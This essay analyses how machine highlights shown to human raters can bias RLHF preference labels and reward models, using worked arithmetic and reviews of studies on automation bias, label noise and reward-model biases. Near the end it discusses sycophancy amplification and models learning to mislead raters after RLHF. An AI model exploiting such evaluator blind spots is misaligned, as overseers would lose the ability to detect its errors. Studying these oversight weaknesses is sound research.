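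A cue can also help people find a type of fault they would not have thought to look for. In *Primers or Reminders?*, Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli showed some of their 85 developers a comment from an earlier reviewer. Tufano and colleagues summarise the result as showing that such comments can help reviewers find specific types of bug they would otherwise overlook. This effect has no close equivalent in mammography, because a mark on one spot does little to suggest a new kind of abnormality. In text, a highlight on one invented quotation might well prompt a rater to check the others.

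### How far mammography is a guide

Partial marking also occurs in text and code. Highlighters miss many of the problems that people care about, and people who start from a machine's work tend to concentrate on what it found. The evidence for harm on unmarked errors is weaker. Unlike the Seattle mammography study, none of the text and code experiments above measured how often people caught marked and unmarked errors with and without the cue. They show more firmly that people accept suggestions and become more alike, which is closer to commission than to omission. Fact-checking experiments can separate the cases better because each sentence has a known answer.

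Text also has errors that no highlight can mark, such as omissions. If an answer about a drug leaves out a dangerous interaction, there is no passage to colour, and the highlighter may not detect the gap. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a 2026 study of AI-written clinical notes, found that language models used as judges are better at checking what a note contains than at detecting what is missing. A rater who relies on highlights could therefore overlook omissions even if the highlighter catches every false statement.

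Errors in text are usually much more common than cancers in screening, though how common depends on what counts as an error. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), annotators found some fault in 42% of short machine-written summaries, but only 7% of all the summaries contained something plainly incorrect. The highlighter from the earlier example marks 80% of faulty items and 10% of clean ones. If 42% of items are faulty, about one in seven of those it leaves unmarked has a fault. That falls to about one in 60 if 7% are faulty, and about one in 750 if 0.6% are, as in breast screening.

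Raters therefore have more reason than radiologists to keep checking unmarked material, and more chances to notice that the highlighter misses errors. People search less thoroughly when targets are rare, so highlights may also narrow search less in text. But when unmarked errors are common, the same percentage-point drop in detecting them means more missed errors.

The most important difference for preference labels may be that they have no known answer, so a cue can change the majority's choice on tone or helpfulness without anyone being demonstrably wrong. Experts disagree on some labels even without a cue. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that agreement between experts fell from 93% to 60% on texts where language models also disagreed. On such texts, a single model's suggestion could produce a consensus that neither the experts nor the models support.

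Differences in training predict automation bias less reliably than they seem to. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that the bias was strongest among crowd workers with no stake in the task, and weak or absent among experts doing something close to their real work. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of event data, expert annotators adopted only 60% of the details that an AI had extracted. But the radiologists who followed wrong AI advice and the policy specialists who moved towards GPT-4's labels were also experts.

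Highlights may even do less harm to crowd workers' feedback. Only 24% of the annotators in *Real-World Summarization* passed its attention checks, and when experts reviewed a sample of the errors they had marked, slightly over half were not errors. A rater who would catch 20% of the unhighlighted errors without help can lose at most 20 percentage points on them, much less than a rater who would catch 70% could lose. Highlights could therefore do the most harm to the work of the most careful raters, as the British mammography trial tentatively suggested for its best readers.

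## How highlights tilt a choice between two responses

When a rater compares two responses, every fault they find in one counts in favour of the other, whereas in breast screening a mark on one woman's mammogram doesn't change anyone else's result. If a highlighter is better at finding one kind of error, raters will tend to reject the response with that kind of error and choose the one whose error the highlighter missed. This can happen even when the highlights help raters find more errors of both kinds.

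### Two equally flawed responses

Suppose response X contains a factual error and response Y contains an equally serious error of reasoning. The highlighter marks 80% of factual errors but only 20% of reasoning errors. Without highlights, raters catch half of the errors of either kind. With highlights, they catch 80% of marked errors and 35% of unmarked ones. These rates are invented, but they follow the pattern in the mammography studies. The chances that a rater catches each error are then

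X's error: 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 71%

Y's error: 0.2 × 0.80 + 0.8 × 0.35 = 44%

The average rises from 50% to 57.5%, so a developer who only counts the errors caught would conclude that the highlights work.

A rater who catches only one of the errors picks the other response. A rater who catches both or neither has no reason to favour either response and, in effect, tosses a coin. So

P(rater picks Y) = P(catches only X's error) + ½ × P(catches both or neither)

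This simplifies to ½ + ½ × (0.71 − 0.44), or 63.5%. Without highlights it would be 50%.

The tilt of 13.5 percentage points is half of the gap in detection, and that gap is itself a product:

(0.80 − 0.20) × (0.80 − 0.35) = 0.27

The first bracket is the difference between the highlighter's coverage of the two kinds of error, and the second is the difference a mark makes to the rater. A poor highlighter that marks 20% of each kind of error therefore causes no tilt. Improving a highlighter can increase the tilt. If its coverage of factual errors rose from 80% to 95% while its coverage of reasoning errors stayed at 20%, raters would pick Y about 67% of the time.

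Most of the tilt in this example doesn't depend on over-reliance. If raters still caught 50% of unmarked errors, as they do without highlights, they would catch 74% of the factual errors and 56% of the reasoning errors, and would still pick Y 59% of the time. Warning raters not to trust unmarked passages could therefore remove at most a third of the tilt.

Majority voting makes the tilt larger. If five raters each independently pick Y with a probability of 63.5%, a majority picks Y 74% of the time. Majority votes magnified the influence of GPT-4's suggested labels in the same way in the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues.

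In a real tool, all five raters would usually see the same marks, which changes the figure slightly. The highlighter marks only X's error in 64% of pairs. Each rater then has a 72.5% chance of picking Y, and the majority picks Y 87% of the time. In another 4% of pairs, it marks only Y's error, and the majority picks Y just 13% of the time. In the remaining pairs, it marks both errors or neither, and the majority is equally likely to pick X or Y. Overall, the majority picks Y 72% of the time, and with more raters that share would approach 80%.

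The two responses in a real pair are seldom equally bad. Suppose one error is more serious, and a rater who catches both picks the response with the lesser error. If catching one error doesn't affect the chance of catching the other, raters make the right choice this often:

| More serious error | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | 62.5% | 79.1% |
| Reasoning error | 62.5% | 52.1% |
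| Average, if both cases are equally common | 62.5% | 65.6% |

A study that reported only overall accuracy would show a three-point gain, but not that raters had become little better than chance on half of the pairs.

### Errors with nothing to mark

A highlighter can miss a reasoning error when each sentence is true but the inference from one to the next is wrong. Missing content is even harder to highlight because there is no passage to mark.

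*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* measured how much worse language models are at finding omissions than added or altered content. The researchers built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with a clean note and a copy containing one error. In 298 pairs the copy left out a fact from the consultation, and in the other 202 it contained something added or altered. They tested whether a language model used as a judge would score the faulty copy below the clean one, counting ties as half a success. Across eight versions of the judge, the success rate was 79% to 94% for added or altered content and 50% to 63% for omissions, compared with 50% for guessing.

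Telling the judge to check for missing content as well mainly made it flag more notes. When it had to give a yes-or-no verdict, it flagged 40% to 42% of notes with omissions but also 32% of complete ones. Having the model first list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better. It still missed most omissions, detecting up to 37% of them, but it raised false alarms on only 6% of clean notes.

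All eight versions used the same model, which answered without reasoning first, so a stronger set-up might narrow the gap. A model from a second family did better on single notes but was still much worse at catching omissions than other errors.

People may not share this weakness. The same paper cites an experiment in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients and caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each. The task was different, so the comparison is loose. But if the result holds for chatbot answers, raters without highlights would catch both kinds of error about equally often, as in the invented example, and highlights would make them better at catching one kind than the other.

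One advantage of comparing two responses is that a fact missing from one may be present in the other, where a tool can point to it. In DxHF, for instance, a claim with no link to the other response could alert the rater that the other response may have left it out. This can't help if both responses leave out the same fact.

False marks can add to the bias against fuller answers. The highlighter from the earlier examples marks 10% of correct sentences. In an answer of 20 correct sentences, it makes two false marks on average and has an 88% chance of making at least one. In an answer of five correct sentences, it makes half a false mark on average and has a 41% chance of making at least one. If the longer answer's extra length comes from a necessary warning, the highlighter gives raters more reasons to doubt that answer, and no highlight shows them that the shorter one leaves the warning out.

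### The nearest experiments

No published trial appears to have randomly shown or hidden machine-generated highlights while people chose between two responses. How much highlights tilt real preference data is therefore unknown, and the evidence comes from experiments that partly resemble this situation.

In the closest study, by Shi and colleagues, a tool called DxHF raised agreement with existing preference labels by 4.7 percentage points. Its claims, links and fading are themselves cues. GPT-4 writes the claims and a keyword for each link, and another model decides which claims to fade.

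The result, about 38 extra agreements in 800 comparisons, is evidence that cues can help people compare long answers. However, the study used only ten pairs of responses, so it can't show whether people became worse on some kinds of pair, as in the table above. Shi and colleagues also never varied the quality of the cues, for instance by fading a decisive claim. They acknowledge that the tool could introduce bias from the language model that picks out the points. They also found that its users' choices moved closer to the consensus, which they count as an advantage. That would be an advantage if the tool removed careless mistakes, but raters would also agree more if the tool tilted them all the same way.

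Splitting a response into claims could hide reasoning errors in particular, because a conclusion that doesn't follow may look reasonable on its own. Shi and colleagues say that DxHF is poorly suited to judging the coherence, tone or style of a whole text. One participant warned that with DxHF "you do not read the text as a whole".

A smaller test with 36 people compared versions of the tool to separate the effects of its features. Accuracy was 66.7% with the full tool, 65.7% without the links and 63% without the fading. Each person made three comparisons per version, so the largest gap amounts to about four comparisons out of 108, which is too small to show which feature affects accuracy.

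OpenAI researchers had tried showing raters written criticisms during comparisons a few years earlier. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), they treated the combined judgement of five unassisted people as the right answer. Criticisms written by people significantly improved a single rater's accuracy, but the gains from model-written ones were within the noise. The researchers dropped the experiment because it needed too much labelling. Today's models write better criticisms, so this result is weak evidence about how much theirs would help. Using the five people's judgement as the right answer is also a problem, because a rater who believed a criticism that revealed an error all five had missed would be marked wrong.

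The evidence is better for scores given to single outputs. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, had professional translators mark errors in English-to-German machine translations and score each translation out of 100. When GPT-4 had already marked suspected errors, the translators' final annotations had an average of 1.63 marked errors per passage, compared with 0.45 without AI. The average score was 76.7 with AI and 81.8 without.

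The translators may have been right to give lower scores, since they could have overlooked real errors when working alone. A general drop in scores wouldn't change which translation scores higher, but if GPT-4 found one system's errors more easily than another's, that system would lose more points.

Zouhar and colleagues also planted errors that the AI left unmarked. Translators marked 71% of these with AI assistance and 56% without it, the opposite of the mammography results. But the planted errors were conspicuous. In one, the words "squirrels are never" replaced the end of a sentence about a meeting. Translators' scores were less sensitive to the planted errors with AI assistance, ranking the original above the corrupted version 76% of the time, compared with 86% without it. It is uncertain whether the AI's marks would make people miss subtler translation errors, but marks can tilt a choice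 between two responses without doing so.

### What the screen can do to a preference

Randomized experiments show that a display can change people's choices even when the options stay the same. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, taught people the rules of a game in which a vehicle crosses a grid and gains or loses points. The participants then compared pairs of short paths. One group saw the points that each path had earned. Another saw each path's regret, which measures how far its moves fell short of the best possible play. A control group saw only the paths.

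These two measures can rank the paths differently, since a vehicle may collect more coins on one path but make better progress towards the goal on the other. Nobody told the participants to use the number on display, but in both groups, of around 40 people each, it shifted their choices towards the path that scored better on it (p < 0.01). This is fairly strong evidence that displaying one aspect of quality makes people give it more weight. A highlighter that marks factual errors also makes one aspect of quality more visible than the others, but the numbers in the game were always correct, and text has no such exact score.

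The wording of the question had a weaker effect. In another experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?", while the other groups answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" Only the question about outcomes significantly shifted choices towards the way of judging it was meant to encourage, and the effect was small. With nine people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect from the other question. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question designed to encourage one way of judging unexpectedly shifted choices towards another.

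People's choices also correlate with features of the responses themselves. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed researchers' judgements in 12,249 comparisons of answers to scientific questions. An increase of one standard deviation in a response's lead in number of citations was associated with a 3.5 percentage point lower chance of winning. The same increase in the diversity of its sources was associated with a 1.8 point higher chance. The analysis controlled for length and amount of unique content, but it was not an experiment, so other differences between the responses could explain these results.

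Citations are part of the response, while highlights are added by the rating tool, but both point the reader to evidence. Hou and colleagues also had four language models judge the same pairs. One model penalised extra citations by 12.8 points, compared with 3.5 for people, and all four favoured diverse sources more strongly than people did. If a model with such preferences also chose the highlights, raters might adopt some of them, but the study did not test this.

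Cues probably have the most influence when the rater has no settled opinion. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is common, because people often construct a preference on the spot from the context. In ratings of whether content was harmful, removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict for 18.6% of prompts. Those verdicts depended on which raters were included, so a small influence could change them, although the finding doesn't show that a cue would have done so.

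### Where cues can enter preference data

Some developers now ask people for more than a choice between two responses. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlight the passages they like or dislike and give reasons. A language model then rewrites the disliked passages one at a time, and each version of the response is paired with the next for training, with the later version marked as preferred. The annotators marked 1,303 disliked passages in 277 responses. Annotating two responses this way took 455 seconds, 9% longer than choosing between them, and yielded about ten training pairs instead of one. Human judges preferred the resulting model to one trained on ordinary choices, although the confidence interval only just excluded no difference.

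People made these highlights without machine help, so they aren't cues in the sense used here. But a developer could easily have a model mark passages first and ask people to correct the marks. CH-Wang and colleagues mention a further step, which is to have a language model supply all of this feedback.

Having the machine mark passages first would tilt the training data toward factual errors, even though raters don't choose between responses. At the detection rates in the invented example, unaided raters would highlight 50 of 100 factual errors and 50 of 100 reasoning errors, while raters who saw the machine's marks would highlight 71 factual errors and 44 reasoning errors. The share of corrections that deal with reasoning would therefore fall from 50% to 38%.

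Machine-generated highlights could be especially influential here because annotators working alone rarely highlight the same passages. CH-Wang and colleagues found moderate agreement on which response was better but negligible agreement on which exact passages to highlight. They point out that annotators didn't have to list every fault and might have endorsed many of one another's highlights. With many acceptable passages to choose from, annotators could follow the machine's selection without accepting any highlight they thought was wrong.

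In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, human annotators already receive cues, because they see a description of each pair of responses, written by language models, before they decide. The description covers the type of task, whether it has an objective answer, how controversial it is and what qualities a good response should have. It also includes a guideline for judging that particular pair. For pairs that the models label as objective, a language model may also have judged each response correct or incorrect in advance.

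The human labels then guide language models that label many more pairs. People fully checked fewer than 500,000 pairs, while the final dataset has 26 million. If the cues influence the human labels, that influence could spread well beyond the pairs people saw.

People who checked 500 of the descriptions agreed with the objectivity label in 87.4% of cases, so some matters of taste were probably labelled as objective and could then have been judged "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers acknowledge that their detailed guidelines leave annotators less freedom and may not fully capture minority preferences.

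The assistance seems to produce better reward models. The starting model had an average benchmark score of 71.0. Adding pairs that people had checked with only the conversation and responses in view raised it to 71.4. With the machine's descriptions the score was 72.1, and with the full procedure, including search engines and language models, it was 74.2. The same annotators worked on a different set of pairs in each condition, and the sets alone could account for differences of up to 0.6 points. The extra 0.7 points with the descriptions are therefore weak evidence that they help, but the gain from the full procedure is too large for the sets alone to explain. None of these averages shows whether the cues tilted particular kinds of choice.

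The comparison with trusted labels has another weakness, which is that the people who made those labels had also seen machine-written descriptions and could consult language models. On objective questions, labels made with both people and language models matched the trusted set 87% of the time, compared with 81% for people working without such tools. On subjective questions, the figures were 77% and 76%. Some of the closer match may come from similar cues rather than better judgement, and telling the two apart would require trusted labels made without these aids.

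## What a reward model learns from tilted labels

In the invented example above, highlights led raters to pick a response with a reasoning error over an equally flawed one with a factual error 63.5% of the time. It follows mathematically that a reward model fitted to those choices gives the response with the reasoning error a higher score, and that training another model on that score can turn a modest tilt into a large one. Experiments on other biases, such as a preference for bullet points, have found similar effects in real models. But no published experiment appears to have tested whether a reward model trained on highlighted comparisons gives higher scores to responses with errors the highlighter missed.

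### From a share of choices to a score

The Bradley-Terry formula also works backwards, from a share of choices to a difference in scores. If raters pick Y, the response with the reasoning error, 63.5% of the time, then the scores that fit best satisfy

r(Y) − r(X) = ln(0.635 / 0.365) ≈ 0.55

Without highlights raters split evenly between X and Y, and the gap is zero.

The reward model can learn this gap only if it can tell the two kinds of error apart. If it can't, it gives X and Y the same score, and the 63.5% looks like ordinary disagreement between raters. A more capable reward model therefore doesn't prevent this tilt, because it distinguishes the errors better and reproduces the tilt more exactly. A weaker one may learn to score something that tends to accompany the errors. Factual errors occur in sentences with names, dates and figures, so a reward model that can't check facts might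 learn to prefer answers with fewer of these details, even when the details are correct.

Mixing in labels from raters who saw no highlights reduces the tilt. If a fifth of the comparisons had highlights, raters would pick Y 52.7% of the time overall, and the gap would be about 0.11. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) uses the same arithmetic for a different suspected cause, that distressing work changes what raters prefer. Its figures are also illustrative. The argument doesn't depend on what causes the tilt.

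### How training enlarges the gap

The developer then trains a model to maximise its average score minus τ times its distance from the starting model. At the best balance between the two, moving a little probability from one response to another can't improve the total. For any two responses A and B, this means that

r(A) − τ ln[p(A) / p₀(A)] = r(B) − τ ln[p(B) / p₀(B)]

where p₀ is the starting model's probability of giving the response and p is the trained model's. Rearranging gives

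p(A) / p(B) = [p₀(A) / p₀(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / τ)

Training multiplies the odds between two responses by exp(gap/τ). With a gap of 0.55, the factor is 1.7 when τ is 1 and about 250 when τ is 0.1. If the starting model was equally likely to write X or Y, the trained model writes Y rather than X 63.5% of the time when τ is 1, exactly as often as raters picked Y, and 99.6% of the time when τ is 0.1. Even the diluted gap of 0.11 would triple the odds when τ is 0.1.

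Researchers often set τ lower still. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) used 0.1 for one training method and 0.01 for another, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used 0.0001. At 0.01 the formula gives a factor of around 10²⁴, which is far too large to be a realistic forecast. Training normally stops long before the model reaches the optimum, and a small τ has less effect when the reward model's scores are close together. The formula is a good guide to the direction of the change and to what makes it larger, but not to its size in a real system.

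### When the model can also answer correctly

The factor of 250 is a comparison between two bad answers, but a model can usually give a correct answer too. Suppose raters also compare each flawed response with a clean one, on which the highlighter makes no false marks. At the detection rates in the example, they choose as follows.

| Comparison | Pick the first, no highlights | Pick the first, with highlights | Score gap, no highlights | Score gap, with highlights |
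|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean over factual error | 75% | 85.5% | 1.10 | 1.65 |
| Clean over reasoning error | 75% | 72% | 1.10 | 1.03 |
| Reasoning error over factual error | 50% | 63.5% | 0 | 0.62 |

The last column assumes equal numbers of the three comparisons. Its bottom figure is 0.62 instead of 0.55 because these raters don't quite follow the Bradley-Terry model. Taken separately, the three comparisons imply score gaps of 1.77, 0.94 and 0.55. No single set of scores can produce all three gaps, so the fit is a compromise.

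In this example, the starting model gives a clean answer half the time and each kind of error a quarter of the time, and training uses τ = 1.

| Answer | Starting model | Trained on labels without highlights | Trained on labels with highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 50% | 75% | 78% |
| Factual error | 25% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Reasoning error | 25% | 12.5% | 14% |

Highlights reduce the overall share of flawed answers from 25% to about 22%. But they slightly raise the rate of reasoning errors, which now make up about two thirds of all errors instead of half. A developer who tracked only the total, or who measured it with the same highlighter, would have no reason to suspect this increase. With τ at 0.1, both kinds of error would nearly disappear in theory, because the clean answer outscores both. The tilt matters most on questions where the model can rarely produce a clean answer, or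 where the reward model can't recognise one.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a general condition for when training makes a fault more common than it was in the starting model. The paper studies sycophancy, defined as agreeing with a user's false belief. Training makes a fault more common exactly when the starting model's responses with the fault have a higher average value of exp(score/τ) than its responses without it. When τ is large, this reduces to comparing the two groups' average scores. When τ is small, a few very high-scoring responses can determine the result, so a fault that raters usually punish may still spread if its best examples score extremely well. A fault that is very rare in the starting model's responses will hardly spread.

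The trained model in the table doesn't meet this condition. Its reasoning errors fell from 25% to 14%, though they would have fallen further without the tilt. The condition is easier to meet on hard questions. With the scores above and a large τ, reasoning errors become more common in training when more than about 62% of the model's other answers contain a factual error. Without highlights, this could not happen in this example, because raters reject both kinds of error equally often.

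Shapira and colleagues also tested the link between scores and behaviour. For each question that contained a user's mistaken belief, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. They then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score (best-of-N selection). As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing responses had the higher average score and less common on the others.

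That is good evidence that a difference in average scores predicts how behaviour will change, but it doesn't show where the difference came from. Shapira and colleagues trace it to raters mathematically, by averaging the log-odds of their choices over pairs in which one response agrees with the user and the other corrects them. Counting wins isn't enough, because a few pairs in which raters overwhelmingly prefer the correction can outweigh many in which they narrowly prefer agreement. However, their experiment started with finished reward models, not with the labels used to train them.

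### Random mistakes and consistent ones

Raters also misread and misclick, but if these slips are random, they shrink the score gaps without favouring either kind of error. Suppose they reverse 10% of choices. Where 75% of raters would have picked the clean response, the recorded share becomes 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%, and the score gap falls from 1.10 to 0.85. Where raters would have split evenly, the recorded split is still even.

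A developer can largely compensate for smaller gaps by lowering τ, since halving every gap has the same effect on the trained model as doubling τ. Lowering τ does not remove a tilt, and it increases the tilt's effect on the choice between two flawed answers.

More data reduces random error in the labels but doesn't remove the bias that highlights introduce. In 100 comparisons of equally flawed responses, unaided raters could easily pick Y 42 or 58 times, and a reward model would learn a preference that isn't there. In 10,000 comparisons, Y's share would almost always be within a percentage point of 50%. With highlights, it would almost always be within a point of 63.5% instead. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) makes the same point about another bias. Annotators tend to favour conventional wording even when two responses are equally correct, and a reward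 model that fits their preferences perfectly can preserve this bias however much data it has.

If the developer knows what share ε of the labels is reversed at random, the original share can be recovered as

(recorded share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

which turns the 70% above back into 75%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of direct preference optimisation with this correction built in. Applied to the tilted comparisons with ε at 10%, it would turn 63.5% into 66.9%. A method designed to remove noise would treat the tilt as signal and strengthen it. To undo a tilt, the developer needs to know which comparisons it affected. In the formal model of *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025), that knowledge is enough to recover the right direction of preference.

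Checks on agreement between raters don't reveal a shared influence either. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that raters who work under the same conditions provide less independent information than their number suggests. In their illustration, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes estimates less precise but doesn't change the average shift. A highlighter that shows every rater the same marks could both shift the average and make the raters look more reliable than they are.

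Mistakes in real labels don't divide neatly into random and consistent ones. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) notes that disagreement tends to concentrate on complex or ambiguous questions. A cue probably influences reviewers most on these questions too.

### Reward models trained on flipped labels

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) examined how well people notice when their recorded preference is wrong, and then how much wrong labels harm a reward model. In the first experiment, 50 online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI responses. After some choices, a page showed the selected response and asked for a reason. For four pairs, the page instead showed the other response, under a heading that said the participant had selected it.

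Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86.2% to 94.2%), and 39 of the 50 participants reported none. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the rejected answer as "specific and accurate", although that answer called Lucifer a planet.

People were somewhat less fooled than the 91% suggests. The reason they gave fitted the response they had chosen in 34.5% of cases, and it clearly fitted the swapped one in only 21%. Most of the rest were too vague to tell. The page also hid the alternative, whereas a normal rating tool often keeps both responses in view. And failing to notice a swap afterwards is different from letting a cue sway the original choice. Still, the result suggests that a developer can't expect to find tilted labels by asking raters to confirm or explain them.

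Language models were an unreliable substitute. Of the 15 that Wu tested as judges, nine almost always objected when calmly told that they had chosen the other response. But most gave way when the user pressed them to reconsider, at a median rate of 91.4% among the 13 models with a sound version of this test.

For the second part, Wu took about 160,000 human comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset, reversed some of the labels at random, and trained a small reward model, DeBERTa, and a larger one, Gemma-2-2B, on the result. The average score gap between preferred and rejected responses halved when 16.3% of labels were reversed for the small model and 32.6% for the larger one. The Bradley-Terry formula predicts about 25% when preferences are mild, so both results are plausible.

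Accuracy on untouched test pairs fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of the labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%. With 50% reversed, the labels carry no information, and accuracy fell by 17.4 points, to about chance. Wu rightly regards this as a warning that the usual test can miss damage. With 10% reversed, the small model changed its preference on 11% of the test pairs, but the gains and losses in accuracy nearly cancelled out. However, the formula also predicts stable accuracy when mistakes are random, because they shrink the gaps between responses without changing their order.

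The damage depended heavily on which labels were wrong. Wu again reversed 30% of the labels, this time choosing either the pairs with the largest score differences or those with the smallest. Reversing the clear pairs left the signal largely intact, while reversing the close ones nearly destroyed it in both models. The small model changed its preference on 40% of test pairs after the close pairs were reversed, compared with 23% after the clear pairs were. If highlights mainly sway close decisions, as seems likely, counting the changed labels would understate the harm. But Wu changed far more labels than a highlighter would. Wu reversed every label among the closest 30% of pairs, while the tilt in the example changes about one choice in seven, and only on pairs where the two responses contain different kinds of error.

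The last test used best-of-N selection. A language model generated 64 responses to each of 200 prompts. Each reward model selected the response it scored highest from up to 64 of them, and the reward model trained on the original labels then scored that selection. Choosing from more candidates helped less as the share of reversed labels grew, and didn't help at all at 50%. Every reward model still gave its own selections higher scores as the number of candidates increased.

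The score rises because the highest of 64 numbers is nearly always larger than the highest of four, even if the numbers mean nothing. This makes it useless as a sign of progress, and a developer should rely on an independent judgement instead. The reward model trained on pure noise tended to give longer responses higher scores, so its scores were not quite random. A reward model with little to learn from its labels may score responses on a superficial feature such as length.

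All of Wu's reversals were simulated, so none came from a highlight. Developers can use the random reversals to estimate how much ordinary carelessness a reward model can tolerate. The random reversals are of little use for predicting the effect of a consistent tilt, which can change the model more with far fewer labels.

### Small tilts in real preference data

Zhang and colleagues directly tested the effect of a consistent tilt in the labels. They removed responses containing lists from a set of about 72,000 comparisons and trained a reward model on the rest. Given two responses that differed only in formatting, the model scored the list version higher just 51% of the time. Adding about 100 pairs in which the list version always won, or 0.14% of the data, raised this to 71.5%, and adding 0.7% raised it to 77.5%. For bold text, adding 0.7% raised the rate from 57.5% to 88%.

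By comparison, randomly reversing 10% of the labels lowered the accuracy of Wu's reward model by less than one point. The two figures measure different things, but they show why the share of bad labels is a poor predictor of the damage. About 500 pairs were enough because they all favored the same direction and nothing else in the data contradicted them. Tilted labels from a highlighter would be weaker in both respects, because the responses would differ in many other ways and 36.5% of the choices would still go against the tilt.

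Training models on these scores with direct preference optimisation made lists and bold text more common in their responses, and methods that keep generating and scoring new responses during training made them more common still. One of these methods produced as much bias after a first round with 20,000 prompts as direct preference optimisation did with all 60,000. Zhang and colleagues explain that a model can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content.

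This could limit how far the result applies to errors, because a model can add bullet points at will but can't easily make reasoning errors in place of factual ones. It could, however, write fewer checkable statements, and a reward model that had learned to associate names and dates with rejected answers would reward this.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, worked backward from biased reward models to their training data. They studied length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to contain more of it, then compared people's and models' preferences on the resulting pairs. Across the five features, the models disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of pairs. The features correlated at +0.36 with reward models' preferences but −0.12 with people's.

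The researchers then looked at 2,500 comparisons from an earlier Skywork collection that all four of their reward models had trained on. When only one response had a list-like structure, it was preferred 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. So an imbalance as large as the invented 63.5% does occur in real data.

Reward models and people disagreed on only about 15% of the rewritten pairs that tested structure, because people also liked the structured version. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs that tested jargon, although the imbalance in the training data was much smaller for jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models can exaggerate slight patterns in their data. That is plausible, since jargon is easier to detect than a good explanation, but the evidence is correlational because they did not compare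 a reward model trained on the original data with one trained on data without the imbalance.

They did train the existing reward models further on new pairs in which the response with the unwanted feature was labeled as worse. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, although it rose slightly for structure and sycophancy, which the models had not been overvaluing. Labels can evidently change such preferences, which makes it more likely that labels helped create them.

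Their result on vagueness is the most relevant to highlights. Reward models and people disagreed on more than half of these pairs too, and the models tended to score answers higher when they made many broad claims and few specific ones. The researchers suggest this may be because raters penalise vague statements less, since these are harder to prove wrong. A highlighter that checks facts would have the same difficulty, because it can mark a wrong date but has nothing to mark in a claim that something happened long ago. Highlights could therefore strengthen reward models' existing bias towards vague answers.

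### When the next highlighter learns from the labels

Developers repeat the cycle of collecting labels and training, so one round can affect the next. After the first round in the example, the model makes nearly twice as many reasoning errors as factual ones. If the developer keeps using the same highlighter, the highlighter now misses a larger share of the errors, because more of them are reasoning errors, which it rarely marks.

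The developer might also train a new highlighter on the errors that raters reported. In the example, raters with highlights report 71% of factual errors and 44% of reasoning errors. If the new highlighter learned these rates perfectly and marked every passage with more than a 50% chance of being reported, it would mark every factual error and no reasoning errors. Raters would then catch 80% of factual errors and 35% of reasoning errors, and pick the response with the reasoning error 72.5% of the time. The score gap would rise from 0.55 to 0.97.

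After that the loop would stop growing, because another highlighter trained on the new reports would mark the same passages. The outcome also depends on the threshold. If the highlighter marked anything with at least a 40% chance of being reported, it would mark both kinds of error and the tilt would disappear. Raters might also notice the growing number of unmarked errors and read more carefully. A developer can avoid this part of the loop by training the highlighter on planted or independently checked errors instead of raters' reports.

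The trained model can accumulate a tilt in a different way if each round starts from the model that the last one produced. When τ is 1, a constant gap of 0.55 then multiplies the odds by 1.7 each round, and by about nine after four rounds. If each round starts again from the original model, the factor stays at 1.7.

Wolf and colleagues, who ran four rounds of training with new labels in each, also found that restarting worked best. Labels on the model's latest responses corrected many of the reward model's mistakes, so the trained model exploited them less, although the gains became small after the third round. Models that continued from an earlier, badly over-trained version often failed to recover. The results are encouraging for repeated training, but a fixed reward model stood in for the human raters, and its preferences counted as correct by definition. New labels bring the reward model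 closer to the preferences of whoever provides them, so if highlights tilt the raters in every round, the reward model moves closer to those tilted preferences.

A trained model might learn to make errors that raters can't detect, since it receives the same reward for an unnoticed error as for no error. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) reported that after RLHF, the rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1% on a reading task and 18.3% on a programming task. However, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, found major bugs in the training set-up. When they fixed these for one of the experiments, the evidence for the claim disappeared. Although the incentive is clear enough, the study is weak evidence that training produces this behavior.

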